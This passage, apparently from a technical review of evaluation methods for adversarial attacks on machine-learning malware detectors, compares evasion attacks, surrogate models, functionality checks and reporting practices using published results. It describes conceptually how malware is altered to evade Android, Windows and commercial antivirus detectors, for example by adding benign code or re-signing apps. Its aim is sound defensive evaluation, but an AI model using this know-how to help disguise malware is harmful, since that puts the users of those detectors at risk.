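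These differences can also distort comparisons between attacks. The paper that introduced the ODS-RGF attack gave it four surrogate models and compared it with the older Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first tries images prepared on the surrogates and queries the target further only for those that fail.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success | Average queries |
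|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as the original Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as a version of Square Attack with the same resources. Its apparent advantage therefore came from the surrogates. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only under the same assumptions, and adapting older attacks to use any extra knowledge the new attack has. *REPLICANT* follows this rule for malware by giving earlier attacks the same surrogate information as its own attack.

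### Surrogates trained on a detector's verdicts

Some attackers can use the target to label their data. Rigaki and Garcia tested this with published malware classifiers and four commercial antivirus products, using only benign-or-malicious verdicts. They measured how closely each surrogate copied its target by

agreement = (test files that get the same verdict from both) / (all test files).

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a decision-tree surrogate reached 90.8% agreement with the 2018 EMBER model after 25,000 queries with randomly chosen files. Agreement rose to 97.3% when the attacker chose the files on which the surrogate was least certain. That was higher than the 95.9% reached with labels for all 200,000 available files.

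The antivirus products were harder to copy because the attacker knew neither their features nor their training data. Rigaki and Garcia allowed 4,000 queries per product and trained surrogate models on the products' answers and public EMBER data, which came with its own labels. They then prepared files against these surrogates using GAMMA, an attack that adds sections of benign programs to malware. The table gives detection before and after the attack, first with the products offline and then after connecting to the internet and updating.

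| Product | Highest agreement | Detection offline | Detection online |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 97.4% | 89.0% → 56.2% | 88.9% → 58.2% |
| AV2 | 99.0% | 100% → 98.8% | 100% → 97.8% |
| AV3 | 98.6% | 77.1% → 47.7% | 99.3% → 82.1% |
| AV4 | 96.9% | 82.5% → 76.6% | 99.9% → 99.9% |

High agreement between a surrogate and its target did not ensure evasion. The surrogate for AV2 had the highest agreement, yet the attack barely lowered AV2's detection rate. Agreement was measured on unmodified files, most of which are easy to classify. AV2 classified 99.94% of the test files correctly, so a surrogate that had learned only the true labels would agree with it almost as often, without learning its particular weaknesses. Modified malware may fall in parts of the feature space that the agreement test did not cover.

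The queries may have added little. Rigaki and Garcia also prepared files on the published EMBER and SOREL-20M models, neither of which was trained on the antivirus products' verdicts. These files worked about as well against the products as files prepared on surrogates that were trained on those verdicts, so a surrogate labelled by the target is not necessarily stronger.

The comparison is limited because the attacks did not use the surrogates' gradients, and gradient-based attacks might have benefited more from a close copy. The malware also came from files that overlapped the EMBER test set, and Rigaki and Garcia expect fixed public models to become less useful as malware changes. Preparing files directly against the antivirus products worked better than using any surrogate, but it was so slow that they stopped one run after 24 hours.

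To test the effect of querying with unfamiliar data, they also trained surrogates for the two SOREL-20M models by submitting EMBER files, less than 14% of which were in the SOREL-20M dataset. For one type of decision-tree surrogate, agreement with the target fell from 98.9% to 96.3% on one model and from 98.7% to 96.5% on the other. However, the targets classified EMBER files poorly, with false-positive rates of 8% and 11% even at a raised threshold, so some of the lost agreement may come from their erratic classifications of unfamiliar files. The test did not measure evasion, so it doesn't show how much the mismatch would reduce the number of successful attacks.

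The 14% is a share of EMBER, which contains about a million files. SOREL-20M contains about 20 million, so the shared files make up less than 1% of it. The 70% in the digit test is the share of the victim's data that the attacker had. Readers need the denominator to interpret an overlap figure, just as they do for an attack success rate.

### When target and surrogate share a training set

Public datasets usually come with a fixed training portion, and it is easy to train both the surrogate and the target on it. According to Rigaki and Garcia, security papers often use parts of one dataset for both models. If the two differ only in architecture, the attacker has every training example and feature, and lacks only the target's learning algorithm and parameters.

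A test that gives the attacker the target's training examples and labels is useful when that data is public, as it is for the EMBER model. Calling the test black-box and applying the result to a detector trained on private data is a mistake, because readers will assume the attacker was an outsider. The attack may then seem more practical than it is, and the detector weaker. The test also doesn't show the worst case, because the attacker lacks the model's parameters.

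Demontis and colleagues avoided the problem by training their surrogates on separate data, as did *REPLICANT*. *REPLICANT*'s learned strategy was almost unaffected when the surrogate and target were trained on data from different periods, but a difference in period doesn't measure how much the data overlap. Neither study compared using separate data with using the target's own training files.

It remains uncertain how overlap between the attacker's and the detector's training data affects malware evasion. Rigaki and Garcia mention earlier work by Rosenberg and colleagues that varied both this overlap and the number of features, but all the data came from EMBER, so the results don't cover attackers who collect files independently.

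To isolate the effect of the attacker's training data, an evaluator would keep the target, the architecture and the number of training files fixed. The evaluator would train several surrogates, each from a new random start, on each of three datasets: the target's own training files, other files from the same source and an independent collection. The difference in attack success between white-box access and the first group of surrogates would show how much knowing the exact parameters helps the attacker. The difference between the first two groups would show how much having the target's own files helps, and any further drop with the independent collection would show the effect of gathering data elsewhere.

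## How the choice of attack changes the result

Two evaluators can assume attackers with the same knowledge of the model and the same training data and still measure different drops in detection. One may let the attacker change more of each file, use a better method to find changes that evade detection, or search for longer.

### The parts of an attack

Four choices define an attack: whether it alters features or real files, which changes it may make, what guides its search, and how large its budget is. The table compares five attacks. Li and colleagues ran PGD (projected gradient descent) and MalGuise against AdvDA. The σ-binary attack comes from *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, and the Android attacks come from *REPLICANT* and *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026).

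| Attack | What it alters | Permitted changes | Guide for the search | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Features | A small shift in every number | Target's gradients | Size of the shift, 20 steps |
| σ-binary | Features | Switching features on or off | Target's gradients | Number of features, 10,000 steps |
| MalGuise | Windows programs | Rerouted function calls and inert code | Target's scores | 6 rounds of 40 trials, 5% growth |
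| REPLICANT | Android apps, modelled by their features | Adding code from benign apps | A surrogate and the target's verdicts | 20 queries |
| DroidBreaker, black-box version | Android apps | Adding or disguising components | Target's scores | 40 queries, 300 changes |

Let C(x) be the set of all versions of a malicious file x that the permitted changes and the budget allow, including x itself. The file can evade a detector with threshold θ if

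min f(x′) < θ, taken over all x′ in C(x).

The worst-case d1 is the share of malicious files whose lowest-scoring version still reaches the threshold. Allowing more changes or a larger budget enlarges C(x), which can lower the worst-case d1 but never raise it. A real search tries only some of the versions, so the measured d1 is at or above the worst case. Better guidance, such as gradients, brings the measured d1 closer to the worst case but does not enlarge C(x).

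If two attacks allow different sets of changes, and neither set contains the other, either attack may do more damage. PGD can shift every number slightly, while MalGuise affects fewer numbers but can change them by a large amount. A detector can withstand every change that one attack allows and still fail against the other. For the same reason, a feature-space attack does not always give the worst case for real files. Its C(x) may include versions that no program could produce, which makes the detector look weaker than it is, and may exclude large changes that a real program could contain, which makes it look stronger than it is.

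### One detector under two attacks

PGD starts from a random point near AdvDA's input image, then repeatedly shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error and trims any shift that exceeds the limit. MalGuise tries changes to the program itself, converts each modified program to an image, and uses AdvDA's score to choose which change to keep at the end of each round.

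Li and colleagues ran both attacks against every version of AdvDA, including the DART versions trained against PGD and the two versions trained against MalGuise. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over five months and three false-positive rates. The DART versions shown were trained on pixel shifts of up to 2 out of 255.

| Version of AdvDA | PGD, up to 2 steps | PGD, up to 8 steps | MalGuise |
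|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% |
| DART (clean) | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% |
| DART (adv) | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| DART (kl) | 3.7% | 86.7% | 11.6% |
| MalGuise (clean) | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise (adv) | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |

DART (adv) cut the ASR of the weaker PGD attack from 100% to 3.2% but showed no improvement against MalGuise, so a paper that tested it with only one of these attacks would reach a different conclusion depending on which it chose. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Across all six DART versions, the average ASR under MalGuise ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% for the undefended model. With standard deviations of 7 to 14 points between months, these differences are too small to show that DART helped or hurt.

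These results are evidence against using unrealistic feature-space attacks to harden a malware detector against realistic ones. However, they come from one detector and one pair of attacks, and a defence against one attack might work better against the other if both changed the input in similar ways.

Li and colleagues attribute the low 12.9% to AdvDA's design. MalGuise alters small, scattered parts of the image, and they argue that a network first trained on ordinary photographs responds mainly to large patterns. AdvDA then compresses its input further to remove differences between old and new malware. This would leave MalGuise with little change in the score to guide its search. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. MalConv, which MalGuise evaded more than 90% of the time, differs from AdvDA in several ways. It reads raw bytes, uses another type of network and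 does not adapt to new malware.

PGD also has more access than MalGuise, because it uses AdvDA's gradients while MalGuise uses only its scores. To tell how much of the 87-point gap comes from access and how much from the kind of change each attack makes, an evaluator would need to test a version of MalGuise that uses gradients, or a pixel attack that uses only scores.

Li and colleagues suggest running a PGD-trained model and a MalGuise-trained model side by side and flagging a file if either one detects it. An attacker would then have to evade both, but the pair would also produce the false alarms of both. If each model wrongly flags 1% of benign files, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%, so a fair comparison with a single model would need stricter thresholds for both models in the pair.

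### Attacks on real apps

*DroidBreaker* comes closer to separating the effect of access from the effect of the kind of change, because it compares a feature-space attack and a problem-space attack that both have white-box access. Scano and colleagues tested them against Drebin and SecSVM, using 100 malicious apps that the detectors already flagged. Drebin is a linear model that records which permissions, function calls and web addresses an app contains, and SecSVM is a version hardened against evasion. Both attacks succeeded every time and needed to change an average of 1.0 feature on Drebin and 6.2 on SecSVM.

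Here, restricting the attacker to real apps did not weaken the attack. Drebin's features probably explain much of the difference from AdvDA. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular component, so an attacker can often edit the app to change that feature. The individual pixels of a program's image don't correspond to the program in such a simple way.

A change to an app can still have side effects on other features. DroidBreaker records these in a matrix E with a row for each feature and a column for each available change. An entry is +1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 if it has no effect. If t lists which changes the attacker makes, the new features are approximately

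x′ = x + E t,

with values above 1 or below 0 trimmed back. For a linear detector with weights w, the effect of each change on the score is the corresponding entry of w · E. In an example that Scano and colleagues give, the change that hides the most suspicious feature also adds another feature whose weight cancels the benefit. A different change, which looks weaker when considered alone, lowers the score by 0.5 and is the better choice.

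In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements for problem-space attacks. The changes must be possible on the platform, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, simple preprocessing must not remove the changes, and the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Scano and colleagues accept the first two but argue that the last two should not be strict requirements. They say that no machine-learning malware detector yet applies such preprocessing, and that nobody has tested whether people find the modified apps plausible.

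Their argument is reasonable for a detector that works alone. But analysts who review unusual files might reject a strange-looking app that the model passed, and a vendor could later add preprocessing that stops the attack. Each requirement that an evaluator drops also enlarges C(x), so a problem-space test that enforces all four requirements can produce a different attack success rate from one that enforces only two.

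### Whether the modified apps still work

Scano and colleagues also argue that earlier papers checked the second requirement too loosely. Many confirmed only that an app could be rebuilt and installed, or that it started without crashing. Malware often runs in the background, so an app can start normally even after losing its malicious function.

Their own test runs the original and the modified app on a real phone for four minutes each, with a program that operates the interface the same way both times. The modified app passes if it causes no fatal errors and makes the same monitored calls to the Android system as the original. They checked whether every app installed and ran a random subset, usually of 50.

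| Attack | Rebuilds and installs | Runs without fatal errors | Makes the original's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero, black-box | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| ADE, white-box | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

ADE produced no apps from the test malware, so its results come from modified apps its makers had published. The attack that Pierazzi and colleagues released in 2020 produced 4 apps from 100 when used against Drebin, and none of them ran. Scano and colleagues traced the failures to faults in the code and incompatible software versions. After they repaired two faults, all the tested apps ran, but many still failed the comparison of system calls. The number that passed is 32 of 50 in the paper's table but 38 in its text.

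Such failures change how attacks compare. The table below shows results for 100 malicious apps per detector, all of which the detector had flagged before the attack. The attacker had 40 queries per app. The older apps date from 2018 and the newer ones from 2020 to 2022.

| Detector and test apps | DroidBreaker, all evasions | DroidBreaker, working apps | AdvDroidZero, all evasions | AdvDroidZero, working apps |
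|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, older | 94% | 86% | 84% | 48% |
| SecSVM, older | 96% | 88% | 89% | 51% |
| Drebin, newer | 96% | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| SecSVM, newer | 95% | 87% | 33% | 19% |

Against Drebin on the older apps, AdvDroidZero's attack success rate (ASR) is 10 points lower than DroidBreaker's if every evasion counts and 38 points lower if only working apps count. Scano and colleagues estimated the working-app figures by multiplying each ASR by the attack's average pass rate, which was 56% for AdvDroidZero and 92% for DroidBreaker. This assumes that apps that evade detection break as often as the others. The pass rates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 42% to 69% for AdvDroidZero (28 of 50) and about 81% to 97% for DroidBreaker (46 of 50).

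The test may be too strict in some cases. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures happened because the tracing tool could not follow the app, and a missing system call does not prove that the malware has stopped working. The same researchers designed both the test and the attack that does best on it. But AdvDroidZero lost a third of its apps before anyone compared system calls, so the choice of test explains only part of why it did worse.

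### Random changes as a control

Even when every modified app works, an attack can achieve a high ASR without finding the detector's weaknesses if the permitted changes are so powerful that almost any combination succeeds. *REPLICANT* therefore separates the set of available changes from the strategy for choosing among them. It gives nearly every attack the same set and adds a control that randomly chooses both the next change and when to submit the app.

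The attacker modifies an app by adding code fragments from benign apps, choosing from 1,739 to 4,804 fragments depending on the detector's features. The REPLICANT attack learns its strategy by trial and error on a surrogate. At each step, it either adds a fragment or submits the app for a verdict. It gains 100 points for evading detection and loses one point for each added fragment and each failed submission, which encourages it to succeed with few changes and few queries.

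The experiment used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, seven types of detector and three sets of features. Each of its 379,680 "attack evaluations" is a run of one attack under one configuration, covering many apps. Most of these runs tested ten attacks on 1,764 pairs of surrogate and target, with two versions of the dataset and ten repetitions.

The table gives the ASR against each detector within 20 queries, when the surrogate and target have the same design but were trained on different apps. APG, an older attack, picks the fragments that most reduce the surrogate's score.

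| Target detector | Random changes | APG | REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 74.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SecSVM | 54.3% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Random forest | 70.7% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| DeepDrebin | 57.9% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| RAMDA | 82.6% | 64.5% | 99.9% |
| HCC | 81.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| DRMD | 16.8% | 25.2% | 90.2% |

Random changes got 82.6% of malware past RAMDA, a detector designed to resist evasion, while APG got only 64.5% past it. APG's strategy was therefore badly suited to this detector, and testing with APG alone would make RAMDA look much more robust than the plain linear SVM. REPLICANT evaded RAMDA almost every time, but the random control was enough to reveal the problem with APG.

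Testing with random changes alone can also be misleading. Random changes evaded DRMD only 16.8% of the time, and APG did little better, so both made DRMD look far more robust than the other detectors. The gap between DRMD and the most vulnerable detector is about 74 points under APG but only about 10 under REPLICANT. If a guided attack doesn't beat random changes, that suggests the test is weak. Even an attack that does beat them may be far from the worst case.

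These ASRs apply only to malware that all seven detectors flagged. On average, the detectors missed 63.8% of malware from 2022 before any attack, so the attacked apps were a minority. *REPLICANT* normally labels an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flag it. Raising the threshold to four meant that the detectors missed less malware, and the attack's average ASR over all pairings rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

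*REPLICANT* also calculates how each fragment changes an app's features instead of building and running every modified app. It excludes conflicting fragments and limits the permissions and code that each can add. The fragments come from the same line of work as the 2020 attack that Scano and colleagues repaired. If these apps passed testing at the same rate as the repaired attack's, 32 of 50, counting only working malware would reduce the 78.8% to about 50%. The true share could be higher or lower, because the two studies used different apps and checks.

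### How the budget changes the ranking

A defence that works against small changes can fail against larger ones, even when the attack, the attacker's access and the test files stay the same. Li and colleagues trained DART (adv) against shifts of up to 2 pixel steps. At a false-positive rate of 2%, attacks of that size had a success rate of only a few per cent, but the average success rate rose to 70% when shifts of up to 8 steps were allowed. Against a version trained on the larger shifts, the same attack had an average success rate of 9%.

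Li and colleagues conclude that the defence protects only against changes up to roughly the size it was trained for. A shift of 8 steps is about 3% of the pixel scale, so even the stronger attack makes a small change by this measure. But researchers took the limits of 2 and 8 steps from work on images, and neither corresponds to a known amount of effort by a malware author, so it is hard to say which of the two attack success rates is more relevant to a real detector.

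Query limits are easier to interpret because a vendor can restrict how often someone submits files. Scano and colleagues measured the attack success rate at several query limits. The table covers the newer apps and counts every evasion, whether or not the app still worked.

| Queries allowed | DroidBreaker, Drebin | AdvDroidZero, Drebin | DroidBreaker, APIGraph | AdvDroidZero, APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
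| 10 | 95% | 10% | 66% | 9% |
| 20 | 96% | 16% | 77% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 27% | 82% | 27% |
| 40 | 96% | 31% | 85% | 30% |

With 40 queries, AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin 31% of the time, about three times its rate with 10 queries. Its rate was still rising when the test ended. DroidBreaker's evasion rate against Drebin almost stopped rising after the tenth query. DroidBreaker uses up to six queries to find which kinds of component most affect the score. In a test against APIGraph, a detector that groups system functions with similar purposes, this step cut the number of candidate changes from 14,418 to 3,080 on average.

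The attack and the query limit also affect how the detectors compare. Under DroidBreaker, APIGraph looks 29 points more robust than Drebin at 10 queries, but only 11 points more robust at 40. Under AdvDroidZero, the two detectors look almost equally robust at every limit.

An attacker can also gain new ways to modify code after the defender has finished training. *REPLICANT* hardened detectors using half of the available code fragments, then gave a white-box attacker progressively more of them. The attack success rate (ASR) was 8.7% when the attacker had the same half as the defender and 91.3% when it had the full set. Against detectors hardened with APG, the ASR rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The first defence's advantage over APG therefore shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5.

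### Attacks designed around the defence

Some defences add a second model that looks for signs of manipulation. An oblivious attack ignores this model and tries only to fool the malware detector. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If g(x) is the second model's suspicion score and τ its threshold, an adaptive attacker needs a version x′ that satisfies both

f(x′) < θ and g(x′) ≤ τ.

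*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* describes a common way to search for one. The attacker minimises

loss(x′) + λ g(x′),

where the loss is low when the malware detector calls the file benign, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding suspicion. If λ is too small, the second model catches the file. If it is too large, the malware detector does. The attacker tries several values to find a balance.

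Attackers did better when they knew about the second model in the image tests that Miller and colleagues describe. The σ-binary attack, which takes such a model into account, was used on Android malware against four defences that relied on one. It succeeded more than 90% of the time while changing fewer than 10 features, and every time when it could change 20.

An attack can also be weak because of a technical detail unrelated to the defence. Android features are usually 0 or 1, since an app either requests a permission or does not. Many gradient attacks produce fractions such as 0.3, which the evaluator has to round. Rounding at 0.5 discards every small change, including those that made the attack work. The 2025 paper instead switches features one at a time, starting with the largest proposed change, and stops when the detector classifies the app as benign.

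The table shows how this and other choices changed the measured robustness of PAD-SMA, a defence that combines a second model with training on disguised malware. All of these attacks could change any number of features.

| Attack on PAD-SMA | ASR |
|---|---|
| Fifteen gradient attacks in earlier tests | Below 16.55% |
| CW, next-best rounding method | 8.25% |
| CW, improved rounding | 36.82% |
| σ-zero, improved rounding | 79.64% |
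| PGD, one of three variants | 79.90% |
| σ-binary | 94.56% |

Changing only the rounding method more than quadrupled the success rate of CW, an attack first developed for images. Most of the rise above the earlier 16.55% came from existing attacks that the evaluators ran for up to 10,000 steps and tuned to each defence. The new σ-binary attack added about the last 15 percentage points. The earlier tests may have differed in other ways, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole rise.

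These figures have two limits as estimates of real evasion. The attacks altered features, but nobody checked whether a working app could have the altered features. The attacks also started from all the malicious test samples, so the ASR can include malware that PAD-SMA missed before the attack. Despite these limits, the earlier conclusion that PAD-SMA withstands gradient attacks still fails, because these attacks also used gradients.

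When σ-binary could change fewer than 10 features, its attack success rate against PAD-SMA was 36.34%. With a limit of 50, the rate was 89.79%. Tests with weak attacks had underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, but PAD-SMA still made evasion harder than did the four defences that relied on a second model alone.

A defence can look strong if its designers test it with the attack they used to train it. *REPLICANT* hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, the detector trained on disguised malware that an attack had just produced against it. One set of detectors trained against APG and another against the REPLICANT attack. The paper then tested both sets against new white-box versions of both attacks.

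| Hardened with | Average ASR under APG | Average ASR under REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The problem is clearest in the random forest, which had an ASR of 7.8% under APG and 77.4% under REPLICANT after training on APG's output. *REPLICANT* attributes this to APG repeatedly choosing the same few changes, so the detector learns to recognise only those. Training on the more varied REPLICANT samples gave better protection against both attacks on average. HCC, one of the neural networks, was an exception, with an ASR under APG of 51.2% after REPLICANT training and 46.6% after APG training.

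The result also depends on whether the attacker trains a new strategy after the defence is in place. When *REPLICANT* tracked hardened detectors over three years using an attack strategy fixed in advance, the white-box ASR was 0.1%. Strategies newly trained against the hardened detectors achieved the 9.9% in the table. The two tests cover different periods, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing a new defence with old disguised samples or an old strategy mostly shows whether it blocks earlier attacks.

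### Differences between kinds of malicious activity

In security datasets, "attack class" often refers instead to the malicious activity the attacker is trying to hide, such as scanning a network, stealing data or sending spam. An average over these classes can conceal one that the detector detects poorly both before and after the attacker disguises the activity.

Suppose an intrusion detector faces 900 malicious scans and 100 connections that carry stolen data.

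| Category | Samples | Flagged before | Escapes | d0 | ASR | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 900 | 880 | 44 | 97.8% | 5% | 92.9% |
| Data theft | 100 | 40 | 30 | 40% | 75% | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 74 | 92% | 8.0% | 84.6% |

The overall figures describe a fairly robust detector, yet it catches only one in ten disguised data thefts. If category c makes up a share w of the samples, with its own d0 and ASR, then

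overall d0 = Σ w_c × d0_c

overall ASR = Σ (w_c × d0_c × ASR_c) / Σ (w_c × d0_c).

The overall ASR weights each category by the number of its samples flagged before the attack. Data theft makes up 10% of the samples but only 4% of the flagged ones, so its 75% ASR barely affects the average. The worse a detector is at catching a category before the attack, the less that category's vulnerability to disguise affects the overall ASR.

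The averages also depend on the mix of categories, so two evaluators could report different averages for the same detector under the same attack. With 900 data thefts instead of 100, and the same rates within each category, d0 would fall to 68.9% and the ASR would rise to 25.3%.

Results also differ by malware family. In the tests by Jurečková and colleagues, the ASR was about 87% for the Strab family and close to 100% for DCRat, though each family had its own detector. Scano and colleagues tested all the families against the same detectors. They submitted apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus engines, and allowed DroidBreaker 10 queries per app. As a control, they gave the original apps a new digital signature without changing their code. The table gives the average number of engines that flagged an app from each family.

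| Family | Original | New signature only | After DroidBreaker | Further loss after new signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnotua | 19 | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| firead | 17 | 15 | 8 | 47% |
| joker | 23 | 14 | 8 | 43% |
| blacklister | 17 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| zdtad | 22 | 21 | 15 | 29% |
| gappusin | 18 | 16 | 12 | 25% |

DroidBreaker lowered the average share of engines that flagged an app from 27% to 13%, but the control, a new signature alone, lowered it to 22%. The control matters most for joker. Apps from joker and zdtad started with almost the same number of detections, and the joker apps ended with far fewer. DroidBreaker removed six detections from each beyond the effect of the new signature, so the difference between them came from the signature. This suggests that more engines recognised the joker apps by their exact files or certificates than by their contents.

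These numbers count engines, so they are not the detection rate of any single product. The test used 100 apps, an average of at most about 17 per family, so the smaller differences between families could be due to chance. Even so, the average drop of about half does not fit every family, since dnotua lost more than two thirds of its original detections, while gappusin and zdtad lost about a third.

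## How the factors combine and what an evaluator should report

The starting detection rate, the attacker's knowledge and the choice of attack all affect how far an attack lowers a detector's detection rate. The effect of each factor also depends on the others, so an evaluator who tests only one combination can rank two detectors in the wrong order for someone who faces a different attacker.

### Two detectors against two attackers

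This example uses two new invented detectors, again called A and B. An evaluator runs both on the same 1,000 malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, then attacks each detector twice. The attacker has only a surrogate model in the transfer test, but has the detector's parameters in the white-box test. No file that a detector initially missed is detected after an attack, so d1 is d0 × (1 − ASR).

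| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| ASR, transfer | 30% | 20% |
| Still flagged, transfer | 665 | 560 |
| Drop, transfer | 28.5 points | 14 points |
| ASR, white-box | 80% | 60% |
| Still flagged, white-box | 190 | 280 |
| Drop, white-box | 76 points | 42 points |

B has the lower ASR and the smaller drop in both tests. Yet A catches 105 more disguised files than B under transfer, and B catches 90 more than A under white-box access. A keeps more detections than B whenever

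(1 − ASR_A) / (1 − ASR_B) > d0_B / d0_A.

The right-hand side is 700/950, or about 0.74. The left-hand side is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 under transfer and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 under white-box access. A's larger starting total therefore makes up for its higher ASR under transfer but not under white-box access.

A defender who expects both kinds of attacker can weight the two results. If a share q of the disguised files comes from attackers with white-box access, A flags 665 − 475q files and B flags 560 − 280q. A is therefore the better choice unless q exceeds about 0.54. Any undisguised malware also favours A.

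### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose one paper publishes only A's white-box result, 190 files, and another publishes only B's transfer result, 560 files. B appears to catch 370 more, but the two tests differ in both the detector and the attacker. Replacing A with B loses 105 detections under transfer but gains 90 with white-box access. The effect of the detector depends on the attacker, and a reader needs all four results to see this.

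Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes such a disagreement among three comparisons of network intrusion detectors, which each rank the algorithms differently. One reports 99.9% accuracy for a random forest and 98% for two kinds of neural network. Another ranks a different type of neural network first, and a third favours recurrent networks, which process data in sequence. Le argues that evaluation design explains the disagreement better than the algorithms do, because the studies differ in every design choice known to shift accuracy by more than these gaps. Le infers this from published results rather than from a controlled test.

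Arp and colleagues ran a controlled test of one such choice, the source of the malware. They built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, adding 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other, and trained the same kind of linear model on each. With Drebin's features, the model detected 96.4% of the malware from Chinese markets and 84.6% of the malware from Google Play. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign was Google Play's web address, so the model had partly learned where apps came from. The source of the malware can therefore change d0 by about 12 points, even with the same algorithm and no attack.

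Some recent experiments include this kind of control. Herzog and colleagues chose Android partly because many types of detectors use the same Drebin features, so they could change how the detectors represent an app and keep the rest fixed. *REPLICANT* uses the term "attacker parity" for its rule of giving competing attacks the same permitted changes and the same knowledge.

### Worst case and average over several attacks

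An evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine the results. Let D(i, a) be 1 if the detector still flags file i after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. With N files and K attacks, the average remaining detection rate is

average d1 = (1/K) × Σ_a [(1/N) × Σ_i D(i, a)].

The per-sample worst case counts a file as detected only if the detector flags it after every attack:

worst-case d1 = (1/N) × Σ_i min_a D(i, a).

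In the invented example, an attacker who has the parameters can also train a surrogate, and so can use either attack. A is slightly ahead on average, with 42.8% against 42.0% for B. If every file that escapes under transfer also escapes under white-box access, B is clearly ahead in the worst case, with 28% against 19% for A.

The worst case falls further if some files evade detection only under the transfer attack. The published totals are consistent with a worst case anywhere from 0% to 19% for A and from 14% to 28% for B, so they are not enough to rank the two. To do that, the evaluator has to record the verdict on each file after each attack.

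*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting the per-sample worst case, which counts a file as evading the detector if any of the attacks succeeds on it. This avoids conclusions such as "detector A resists the first attack better and detector B the second", which mean little if one of the attacks is weak. The per-file verdicts also show evasions that the white-box search missed.

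An average also depends on how many weak attacks the evaluator includes. Suppose a third attack barely works, so that A still flags 940 files and B flags 690. The averages rise to 59.8% and 51.0%, and A's lead grows from less than one point to almost nine. Adding a weak attack can't raise the worst case. An average is useful if its weights match how often each attack occurs in practice, as in the calculation with q, but defenders rarely know those frequencies.

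The worst-case figure can only fall as the evaluator tries more attacks, so a paper that tests its defence thoroughly may report a lower figure than one that tests carelessly. Two worst cases are comparable only if the evaluators put similar effort into attacking each detector and assumed the same attacker. The worst case for an outsider with only a surrogate should exclude the white-box result.

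### A filled-in report

The table shows what a full report on A and B could contain. Like the counts already given, the other details are invented. In the ASR entries, each detector has two fractions, the first for transfer and the second for white-box access.

| What to report | Entry for A and B | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Target 1%; measured on 5,000 later benign files: A 1.0%, B 0.9% | Rewarding a detector for raising more false alarms |
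| Detection before and after | d0: A 95%, B 70%. d1 under transfer: A 66.5%, B 56%. d1 under white-box access: A 19%, B 28% | Mistaking a low starting point for robustness |
| Counts | A: 950 before, 665 after transfer, 190 after white-box. B: 700, 560, 280. Newly flagged: none | Hiding small samples, or gains that offset losses |
| ASR with its denominator | Escapes divided by files flagged before. A: 285/950, 760/950. B: 140/700, 420/700 | Comparing rates that have different denominators |
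| Sample source and dates | One public collection of Windows programs, January to March 2026; training data ends September 2025 | Confusing old or unusual test files with a difference between detectors |
| Knowledge of model and features | Transfer: features only. White-box: everything | Treating an outsider's failure as general robustness |
| Knowledge of training data | Transfer: 100,000 files from the same source, none of them in the target's training set. White-box: all training files | Presenting an attacker who has the training set as an outsider |
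| Attack and budget | Added content only, at most 5% growth. Transfer: one submission per file. White-box: 2,000 steps; 4,000 gave no improvement | Comparing attackers with different powers, or stopping a search too early |
| Functionality check | Sandbox runs of 100 escaped files per test; 95 to 98 still worked | Counting broken malware as a successful evasion |
| Random-change control | ASR: A 95/950 (10%), B 105/700 (15%) | Crediting the search for what the permitted changes achieve alone |
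| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for d1. Transfer: A 64–69%, B 53–59%. White-box: A 17–22%, B 25–31% | Ranking detectors on chance differences |
| Results by category | White-box, ransomware (200 files): A 170 → 5, B 160 → 80. Other malware (800 files): A 780 → 185, B 540 → 200 | Hiding a category that the detector barely stops |

Some entries change how a reader should interpret others. The transfer attack beats random changes by 20 percentage points on A but by only 5 on B. B may be harder to evade, or the surrogate may resemble A more closely. A second surrogate built to resemble B would help distinguish these explanations. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model and training it on the same data. This makes the test demanding, but it also gives the attacker the defender's training files, so the evaluator has to report that access in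 the entry on training data.

The results by category matter to a company that worries mainly about ransomware. Under white-box access, A catches only 5 of 200 ransomware files, while B catches 80. The two are almost equal on other malware, where A catches 185 files and B catches 200.

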